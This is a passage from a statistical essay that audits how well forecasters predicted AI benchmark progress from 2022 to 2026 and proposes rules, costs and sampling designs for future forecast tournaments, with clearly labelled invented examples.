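Suppose ten forecasters each made ten of the cohort's forecasts, and about five of each forecaster's ten have known outcomes. The forecasters miss by 15 points on average, and the best one misses by 8. Individual misses have a standard deviation of 10 points, so luck gives the average of five misses a variance of 100 / 5 = 20. The ten forecasters' averages have a variance of 25, so differences in skill account for the remaining 5, and *B* is 5 / 25 = 0.2. The best forecaster's corrected average miss is 15 − 0.2 × 7 = 13.6 points, so most of the seven-point lead was probably luck.

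Efron and Morris used shrinkage to predict baseball players' batting averages in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*. Shrinkage reduces the total error over a group, but it can be unfair to individuals, because an exceptional forecaster with only five outcomes will look nearly average.

The estimate of true skill is also uncertain here. With ten forecasters, the variance of 25 could easily be off by 10 or more, which would be enough to reduce *B* to zero or more than double it. Shrinkage also doesn't replace missing outcomes. If the worst forecasters have left the record, every estimate shrinks towards an average that is too good.

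### Outcomes that move together

One new model can set records on many benchmarks at once, so 48 outcomes may contain much less evidence than 48 independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent outcomes that would give an equally precise average. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 48 outcomes provide as much information as 48 / 10.4, or about 4.6, independent outcomes. Adding more benchmarks from the same period hardly helps, because this effective number cannot exceed 1 / 0.2 = 5. Forecasts from other years would help more, since their outcomes would depend on different models.

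Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. Survey statisticians calculate it by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 29 for this cohort. Accounting for correlated errors as well reduces it to about 4.4. If single errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, the weighted mean of +6.0 has a margin of error of about ±14 points, compared with ±5.5 if the errors were independent.

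The wider margin applies to claims about how the same forecasters would do in other periods. It is too wide for claims about this cohort, because a surprising year affects the missing benchmarks too. An auditor could therefore have good evidence that these 100 forecasts were too low on average, but very little evidence that the next 100 will be too low.

### Choosing a method

Some problems need other remedies. Date questions that are still open need the expected-count check, inflated scores need a clean test, and results that probably went missing because they were disappointing need the publication-bias corrections used in medicine.

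| Method | Where it is useful | What should make an auditor distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Outcomes are missing for reasons visible on the day of the forecast, such as obscurity | A few outcomes dominate the result, or it changes greatly with different groups |
| Tipping-point analysis | Nobody knows why the outcomes are missing | The conclusion survives only if the missing errors stay within a range narrower than similar benchmarks show |
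| Worst-case bounds | Few outcomes are missing, or old scores set a floor | The range for a share is narrower than the fraction of missing outcomes, which means that an assumption has slipped in |
| Random follow-up | Extra effort can recover the outcomes | Most of the chosen cases stay missing, or new runs beat every score published at the time |
| Heckman's selection model | Reporting depends on the result, and a lottery or similar factor also affects it | The estimate changes greatly with a different factor, or falls outside the worst-case bounds |
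| Shrinkage | Outcomes are complete enough, but people are quoting the best of many forecasters | The estimated variance of true skill is negative, or the average includes only forecasters who stayed |
| Effective sample size | Outcomes share causes, whether or not any are missing | The margin of error keeps shrinking as the auditor adds benchmarks from the same year |

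## Did forecasters underestimate AI progress from 2022 to 2026?

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress. By Todd's account, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

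Four sets of forecasts can test the claim:

- In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results so far.
- At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked the public to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people answered.
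- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since mid-2025.
- In late 2024 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey.

| Set of forecasts | List fixed in advance? | How much has resolved? | Have the deadlines passed? | Were the scores sound? |
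|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Yes, 172 questions | 38 questions (22%) | For the short-term questions; the next come due in 2030 | Mostly well-known public tests, with some risk of leaked questions |
| AI Digest survey | Yes, 11 questions | 10 questions | Yes | One incomplete test and one outdated starting score |
| LEAP | Yes, in each round | Few questions | Mostly not before the end of 2026 | A major test changed between forecast and result |
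| 2024 survey of researchers | Yes, about 39 tasks | Only tasks that AI can already do | The tasks have no deadlines | The mathematics result has a computer-checked proof |

### A survey that has come due

AI Digest's survey is the cleanest test, because its questions were public before the outcomes and every deadline has passed. Only the question about persuasion has no outcome, because it was cancelled.

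| Benchmark | Top score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the mean error is +6.55 points. Respondents expected an average gain of about 33 points and models gained 40, so progress was about a fifth faster than forecast.

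Part of the Cybench error comes from the survey itself. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that respondents saw a top score of 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, and the mean error over the four tests would have dropped to about +4.

The forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, where a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline. The result was 1.13, but Epoch AI notes that it comes from only five of the seven tasks the question covered. The forecast was too low only if the same model would have averaged more than about 1.03 on the other two. Epoch AI also thinks that two newer, untested models might have scored higher.

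The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast depends on when people answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast below 24% for the end of 2025, which was more than 16 points too low. An early group of 15 forecasters on Metaculus expected 65.7%, which was 25 points too high. A later Metaculus estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%, which was almost exactly right.

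AI Digest's respondents were also unusually bullish, with half expecting that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even this group slightly underestimated benchmark progress, so less bullish groups probably did worse. But the respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The tournament's organisers report the probabilities that each group gave to four AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension.

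| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result is the most surprising, and probably the soundest, since the problems are new each year. But forecasters had to predict the year AI would win gold, so the question resolved early only because AI succeeded. Excluding this question raises the averages to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts.

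If these figures are the probabilities forecasters gave to scores at least as high as the actual ones, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% in the long run. If the three outcomes were independent, that forecaster's three figures would average 12.2% or less about once in 120 times, and 30.0% or less about once in eight. If a single burst of progress in language models decided all three outcomes, those chances rise to about 12% and 30%. So there is fairly good evidence that superforecasters underestimated progress, and only weak evidence that experts did.

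The tournament and Steinhardt's contest both included MATH and MMLU, but the tournament adds evidence because much of its forecasting took place after the jump on MATH at the end of June 2022. It ran from June to October of that year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants could therefore know about the jump and still expect too little progress.

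The same forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. Superforecasters expected facilities to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

The four outcomes also don't cover everything people mean by AI progress. In the tournament Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of publications.

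### Scoring forecasts before the deadline

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and has compared five forecasts with results. The table shows them beside the panel's typical forecasts.

| Quantity | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result so far | Due at the end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score on FrontierMath | Below 32% | 32% | 94% (September 2026) | 2026 |
| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Well below 23% | 23% | 53% (end of 2025) | 2026 |
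| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's measure | About 3 hours | 6 hours | About 3 hours (April 2026) | 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion (July 2026) | 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% | — | 5.7% | 2025 |

Only the forecast about work tasks had come due when Todd wrote. The typical forecast was 1.7 percentage points too low, and the result was inside Todd's range. Todd counts three of the five results as within range and two as misses, in which progress was much faster than forecast.

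An early count like this is skewed in the same way as a record of yes/no questions that resolved before their deadlines. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster predicts the top scores on ten benchmarks as of 31 December, and models will beat five of the predictions by then. By late October they have beaten four. A review then finds four forecasts that were too low, none that were too high and six pending. On 31 December, five forecasts will have been too low and five too high.

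The lopsidedness affects the count of beaten forecasts, but it doesn't change whether each one was too low. The record score on FrontierMath will not fall back below 32%, so Todd's forecast for it was too low whatever happens by the end of the year. Annualised revenue can fall, because it is usually one month's revenue times twelve, so the revenue forecasts can't be judged until December.

The size of the FrontierMath error is less certain than its direction. Todd made the forecast before Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026. If correct answers to every faulty problem had been marked wrong, a model that solved 94% of the sound problems would have scored about 55% on the old version. The error would then be about +23 points instead of +62. The highest score on the old version had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, so the forecast was too low on either version.

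Underestimation is less clear in the METR forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a survey open from 20 April to 11 May. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast but not the other two. Still, the top result had doubled from 1.5 hours while the survey was open, and forecasters had allowed more than seven months for such a rise.

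Some LEAP questions don't test forecasts against events. One asks what share of panellists will say in 2030 that AI most closely matches a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute stopped presenting this figure as the probability of rapid progress after criticism. If panellists in 2030 misjudge the state of AI, a forecaster who predicts their mistake will score better than one who predicts the state of AI correctly.

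### A mathematics forecast that missed by decades

Todd's most striking example comes from the 2024 survey of researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

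This was one of many tasks on the list. The 2023 edition asked about 39, according to the TIME article *Katja Grace*, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the other editions as very similar. None of the tasks has a deadline, so the list is biased towards early events, as date questions usually are.

A longer list makes at least one early success more likely, as a rough calculation shows. If a task has a median date of 2054 and the same chance of success each year, the chance of success by September 2026 is about 4%. If all 39 tasks had been that remote, and independent of one another, the chance of at least one such early success would be about 80%. But many tasks had much earlier dates, and researchers who think an ability is decades away probably give it less than a 4% chance in the first two years. Even so, one early success is weak evidence about the whole list. An auditor would need the expected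 number of successes across all the tasks.

Survey answers of this kind also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in the 2023 edition gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median was 69 years later. The mathematics estimate was more stable, though it moved in the wrong direction. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in 2023 put solving a Millennium Prize problem 27 years away, in about 2050.

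LEAP's experts were much more optimistic but were also surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave a median 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that they disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% and another quarter giving only 30%. If the yearly chance is constant, even 81% by 2040 implies only about a one in ten chance in the first year. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

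### Whether selection can explain misses this large

Todd's defenders could rightly reply that, for an individual forecast, selection affects whether people quote it but cannot turn a result of 32% into one of 94%. The AI Digest survey gives a sense of how much selection can inflate the reported error, because all five benchmark results are known. Someone who quoted only Cybench and OSWorld would report a mean error of +16.3 points instead of +6.55, and someone who quoted only the worst miss would report +20. An error of +62 points is far larger, and even the +23 that remains after a generous allowance for the faulty problems is slightly larger than any error in the survey.

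Other mathematics results also suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, so the Navier–Stokes result was not an isolated success. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens writes that one of the new results had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to see one of his favourite techniques in solutions to two very different problems. These reactions are weaker evidence than forecasts, since people who felt surprised were more likely to write in and nobody had recorded a probability beforehand. But they make it hard to argue that the survey's respondents had simply misunderstood the question.

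However, a few large misses do not show what the average error is. The errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro add up to +92 points. If a panel had ten other benchmark forecasts still pending, an average error of −9.2 points on those would bring the mean for all twelve to zero. That is close to the −7.1-point error on SWE-bench Verified.

The largest misses are also not independent. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problem all concern mathematics, and the same models drove progress on all of them. These misses are very strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about computer use or robotics.

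### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-documented overestimate is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes AI reaching superintelligence within three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario, found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months.

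The figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of predictions, which gave a less flattering figure for their own work than the simple mean over individual predictions (75%) or the median (84%). By July, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90%.

On METR's 80% measure, progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the scenario's team published. That curve contained an error. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the team's model. The audit should score the published curve, because that is what readers saw, and report the corrected curve beside it.

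The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had the top score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score reached only 74.5%. The 72% looks like o3's score of 71.7%, which AI Digest refused to count because it came from the best of five attempts. If so, the scenario overstated both the starting score and the rate of improvement.

By November the same group had revised its view of one part of the scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. However, METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The five-month lead also concerns only one quantity, so it doesn't cancel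 the slower progress on the others.

Company leaders also expected progress too soon. Todd suggests that it would have worked well to assume their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months. Taking up to three times as long as forecast is more than a slight error, although it may be smaller than the opposite error in other groups. The AI Forecast Ledger lists failed predictions by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, but it is biased towards high-profile claims that failed. Todd's counterexample has the opposite bias. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the advance in mathematics in July 2025, and people cite that prediction now because it came true.

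### Politics, public opinion and the economy

Someone who forecasts benchmarks well may not be good at forecasting AI's effects on society. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations by taking steady trends in capability seriously, and that politics has no such trends to extend.

*What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, correctly described chatbots that developed into agents, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, AI persuasion that changes people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological systems. Kokotajlo concedes that there was less propaganda than feared and that the prediction about persuasion was probably wrong. The internet split did not happen. Similarly,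 *AI 2027* described China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but China's leading developers still compete with each other.

Nardo picked these hits and misses from a story without probabilities, so they don't measure a difference in skill. The AI Digest survey provides a small check because the same people answered both kinds of question. They did fairly well on benchmarks, but they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual figure of about 0.6%.

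The economic record is more mixed. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Some of the gap came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, when revenue was actually about $6.4 billion. But even tripling from $6.4 billion, the high end of what many respondents assumed, would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

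Nobody can yet use the tournament's short-term results to choose between optimists and pessimists about long-term risks, either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. But only 38 questions had resolved and participants differed little in accuracy, so this doesn't rule out that short-term skill carries over to long-term forecasts.

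### Which forecasters were too slow, and by how much

Todd is right that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, especially in mathematics. In the one survey with nearly complete results, the typical error was a modest 4 to 7 points over a year. Errors of 20 points or more came mostly from forecasts made before a sudden advance, such as o3 or the mathematics results of 2026.

Todd's explanation of these errors fits the evidence. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also treated equal gains in percentage points as equally difficult, although a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The tournament's results also suggest that people gain little by departing from trends. Individual participants did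 not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the 38 questions concerned things that change slowly.

Some groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress from 2022 to 2026, but not almost everyone did. The superforecasters of 2022 clearly underestimated it, and the researchers surveyed in 2024 greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. The evidence that the tournament's experts underestimated progress is weak, and AI Digest's respondents underestimated benchmark results only slightly. The *AI 2027* team and several company leaders expected faster progress than occurred. Earlier expert surveys don't show a constant bias, since Alexander judged the 2016 milestone forecasts to be about right.

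Superforecasters may no longer be the group that expects the slowest progress. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. They also gave the earliest median date, again 2028, for AI to beat a superforecaster baseline at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of them doubted such a win would mean much, partly because the human baseline dates from 2024 and new AI systems get a chance to beat it every two weeks.

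## Setting up a forecast record before the outcomes are known

Several of the disputes about forecasts for 2022 to 2026 are over rules that nobody set in advance, such as whether scores on a revised test count. Someone starting a tournament or survey now can set and publish those rules before the outcomes are known, much as investigators register drug trials.

### Drawing the benchmarks

The organiser should publish a dated list of benchmarks and then draw from it at random. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) do something similar in *ForecastBench*, a running test of how well AI systems forecast world events. Every two weeks they draw a new set from a bank of 6,435 questions, with equal numbers from each source and an even spread of topics. Some selection remains, because they favour heavily traded questions when they add prediction markets to the bank.

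For AI capabilities, the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in developers' 2025 announcements would be a reasonable starting list. The list omits benchmarks that no developer mentioned, but the organiser could add those from the year's research papers.

Important benchmarks can have a higher chance of selection. Suppose the organiser includes all of the 15 most widely used benchmarks and draws 24 of the other 216 by lottery, so that each of the 24 stands for nine. If the mean signed error is +8 points on the 15 and −1 on the 24, the estimate for the whole list is

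(15 × 8 + 216 × (−1)) / 231 = −0.4 points

The simple mean of the 39 errors would be +2.5. The organiser knows the weights exactly here, whereas an auditor of an old record has to estimate them.

The lottery should use random numbers from a public draw that nobody controls and that takes place after the list is published. Otherwise the organiser could keep redrawing until the sample looked interesting.

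The list should also include tests on which models already do fairly well. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at launch. This is good advice for building tests, but it would make a forecast record lopsided. If the top score is 5% and the forecast is 20%, the outcome can be 80 points above the forecast but only 15 below it.

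### Dates and answer ranges

Most questions should ask about a fixed date. For questions about when something will happen, forecasters should give the probability that it will have happened by each of several scheduled dates, such as the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030. The organiser checks on those dates, regardless of news coverage, and compares the expected number of events with the actual number.

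Karger and colleagues do something similar with questions based on public data, asking for forecasts at eight dates from a week to ten years ahead. Forecasts for different dates on the same question are not independent evidence, so a tournament should publish both the number of question-date pairs and the number of distinct questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), for example, reports a ForecastBench sample with 400 pairs but only 355 distinct questions.

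Answer ranges should cover the whole scale from the start. Manifold replaced a market on the best FrontierMath score of 2025 with one that had more suitable ranges. It planned to do the same for any market where AI exceeded expectations, a policy that adds questions only when progress is fast.

### Writing the fallback rules

A forecast question about a benchmark should name the benchmark's version, as FrontierMath shows. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out a month later, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed similar. A question about the top score on 31 May would have come due while the official scores were in doubt.

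If a question's source disappears, Metaculus administrators try to find an equivalent unless the question forbids it. This allows some questions to be resolved, but the administrators choose the replacement after the original has failed. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which concerns an index that combines many benchmarks, has more specific rules. They cover changes of method, contamination and models tested after the deadline, and they name Eli Lifland as the final judge. But if the meaning of the scores changes, Lifland may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous, so forecasters cannot be sure which number they are predicting.

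The following example leaves less to judgement. CustomsForms is an invented benchmark of 400 tasks, 300 public and 100 private, in which a model fills in a customs declaration from shipping papers. The question, which opens in January 2027, is: "What will be the highest score on the public tasks of CustomsForms, version 1.2, on 31 December 2027?"

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Results appear as usual | The outcome is the top score on the CustomsForms leaderboard at noon UTC on 31 December 2027, with one attempt per task. |
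| A result arrives late | It counts if it appears by 31 January 2028 and the public could use the model by 31 December. |
| The creators revise the test | Only scores on version 1.2 count. If the leaderboard drops that version, the organiser runs an archived copy as described in the next row. |
| The creators retire the test, or no new results appear after June 2027 | In January 2028 the organiser runs version 1.2 on the three models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December. The outcome is the highest score from these runs or any earlier valid result. |
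| Models may have seen the tasks in training | Their scores count. The organiser publishes the best model's score on the private tasks beside the outcome. |
| Nobody can run version 1.2 | The organiser cancels the question and scores forecasts about FreightInvoices, a similar test, instead. Everyone makes both forecasts at the start. |
| Somebody disputes the outcome | Three named members of the Northfield Statistics Institute, an invented body, decide by majority and publish their votes by the end of February 2028. They make no forecasts on the question and do not see other people's. |

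If forecasters also predict scores on a substitute benchmark at the start, the organiser won't have to convert scores from one test to the other later. This doubles the forecasters' work, so an organiser might do it only for benchmarks that seem likely to disappear.

Metaculus uses named panels, which it calls Resolution Councils, but reserves them for questions that might be among the top 1% in impact. Obscure benchmarks may need them more, because fewer outsiders will notice a wrong resolution. The panel should also have no stake in the result. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard of the 2025 AI Digest survey because he was responsible for its resolutions and scoring method. Anonymity removes the public credit for a good score, but it is safer to choose judges who make no forecasts.

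### Paying for runs that nobody else does

The rules for CustomsForms work only if the organiser can pay to run the test. A comparable test, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), cost about $166 to $800 for one run of its 300 web tasks, depending on the model and excluding website hosting. At the same cost per task, one run of all 400 CustomsForms tasks would cost about $220 to $1,070.

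The organiser should budget for the upper end, because the question is about the best score and the best models tend to be expensive. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens (word fragments) and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7 at $1.20. Testing three leading models would then cost about $3,200. Steinhardt's 2021 contest offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark, so a similar budget could pay for the runs and leave some prize money.

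If a third of the 24 randomly drawn benchmarks needed new runs, the total would be about $26,000. Some tests cost far more than others:

- Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found median costs from $22 to $276 per run on seven benchmarks, but one run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost $2,829.
- *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one run of SWE-bench Multimodal at over $2,200 for the most expensive model it lists.
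- *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research skills, estimates more than $300 in model fees and another $360 for hardware.

These figures exclude the staff time needed to get an abandoned benchmark's software working again, which could easily cost more than the run.

Running fewer tasks saves money. Ndzomga found that using only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and kept the ranking of agents nearly the same, but predictions of their actual scores were much less reliable. This method is therefore good enough for forecasting which model will lead, but not how high it will score. To measure the score, the organiser could run a random 100 of the 400 tasks, which costs a quarter as much as running them all but has a margin of error of up to about 8.5 points either way.

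The organiser should also rerun a few benchmarks that still have published results. If the new runs usually score higher or lower than the published ones, readers will know how far to trust the runs that replaced missing results.

### Keeping some tasks private

Private tasks help show how much contamination has raised a score. The test's creators should write the public and private tasks together and split them at random, so that the two sets differ in difficulty only by chance. If the test already exists, someone has to write a private set that matches the public one.

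Benchmark problems are rarely completely private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), all but 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are private, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of them. Testing a closed model also sends the tasks to its developer's servers, so a second uncontaminated test needs new tasks.

One private set gives only a rough answer. If a model scores about 70% on 300 public and 100 private tasks, a gap of less than ten points between the two scores could be due to chance. Averaging the gap over ten such benchmarks would reduce that margin to about three points.

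Fresh tasks are probably the most expensive part of this procedure. OpenAI has experts write tasks privately and reviewers grade the answers, an approach it calls "resource-intensive". The host of an Epoch AI podcast puts the cost of building benchmarks like FrontierMath in the millions of dollars. Most organisers could afford private tasks for only a few important benchmarks.

### What to publish at each review

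Every review should account for all the questions ever asked, as a good fund database keeps the funds that closed. This invented review covers 120 questions. A question is "lost" if its date has passed and nobody has found an outcome.

| Benchmarks | Asked | Resolved | Pending | Cancelled | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 45 | 30 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Randomly drawn | 75 | 31 | 27 | 6 | 11 |
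| All | 120 | 61 | 40 | 7 | 12 |

Of the 80 questions that are no longer pending, 19 (24%) have no outcome. The share is 6% for prominent benchmarks and 35% for the others, so results for the second group call for more caution. The organiser should publish these shares, along with the wording, the forecasts and the reason for each cancellation.

Bosse and colleagues found that an expert with AI assistance needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully, or about 26 hours for 120 questions.

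Karger and colleagues score forecasts on pending market questions against the latest crowd forecast until the real outcome is known. This gives quick feedback, but it would be misleading in a record meant to show whether forecasters as a group underestimate progress. If the crowd does underestimate it, a forecaster who expects more progress will score badly until the event happens.

### Retiring benchmarks

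San Joaquin and colleagues propose a formal procedure for retiring, or "deprecating", benchmarks. The grounds include contamination, wrong answers, saturation, unbalanced data, and outdated tasks or assumptions. Whoever retires a test would publish the reasons, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on how to interpret old results. A government agency or industry group could retire a test whose creators no longer work on it, and developers could appeal.

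A dated notice would help forecast auditors a great deal, because it would often show why the results stopped. San Joaquin and colleagues also want creators to plan from the start how to archive the data and code, which would make later runs much easier.

However, they define deprecation as no longer using a test to evaluate current and future models. Any forecast that came due after a test was deprecated would have no result to be scored against. For example, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that other developers stop too. The top score was then 80.9%, and by September it was 97%. If everyone had followed the advice, the top reported score would have stayed at 80.9%, and a forecast of 90% for September would have looked nine points too high when it was actually seven points too low.

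The proposal allows authorised use of retired tests for research and archiving. A forecasting tournament should qualify, and its organiser could ask for permission when a question opens. It would also help if every retirement notice included results from a final run of the leading models.

A warning label may be enough for a flawed benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page marks the test as "Flawed" but keeps it available. The scores may still not form one continuous series, because in February 2026 Epoch AI substantially upgraded the software that runs the models.

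### Random or relevant questions

The strongest objection to a random draw is that many benchmarks are dull or badly made. Even after Bosse and colleagues filtered their AI-written forecasting questions for quality, experts judged 16.8% of a sample trivial or uninteresting and another 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An organiser can screen benchmarks before the draw, as long as the rules are public and do not depend on how fast scores have risen. One suitable rule is that somebody outside the original team can run the benchmark.

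Forecasters may also ignore tests they have never heard of. Metaculus limits the number of questions it approves so that each gets enough attention, and Karger and colleagues gave human forecasters only 200 questions from a set of 1,000. Recruiting a panel helps. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

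A fixed list also goes out of date quickly. El Filali and Bedar say that benchmarks now go from nearly impossible to saturated within months. Forecasts on a saturated test still resolve, but they soon become too easy to reveal much about the forecaster's skill. The organiser should draw a new sample about every six months and keep following the earlier samples.

Many organisers choose questions by relevance instead, with good reason. The AI Futures Project picks the developments it considers most important to track. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, built one round of questions around whether AI will speed up AI research, as its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains. Someone who has to plan for that possibility will learn more from five questions about it than from fifty about randomly chosen tests. Choosing by relevance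 is also fair to forecasters if organisers do it before the outcomes are known. However, the results apply only to the chosen questions, and people may consider a benchmark important because its scores have recently been rising fast.

A mixed design keeps the advantages of both. Everyone forecasts the 15 important benchmarks, and each person also gets three of the 24 random ones, assigned by lottery. With 200 participants, each random benchmark would get about 25 forecasts. The organiser reports results for the two groups of benchmarks separately, then gives the weighted estimate for the whole list.

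In its first year, the random group is too small to reveal subtle differences. If errors typically vary by about 15 points from one benchmark to another, the mean error across 24 benchmarks has a margin of about six points. Pooling three annual draws would reduce that margin to about 3.5 points.
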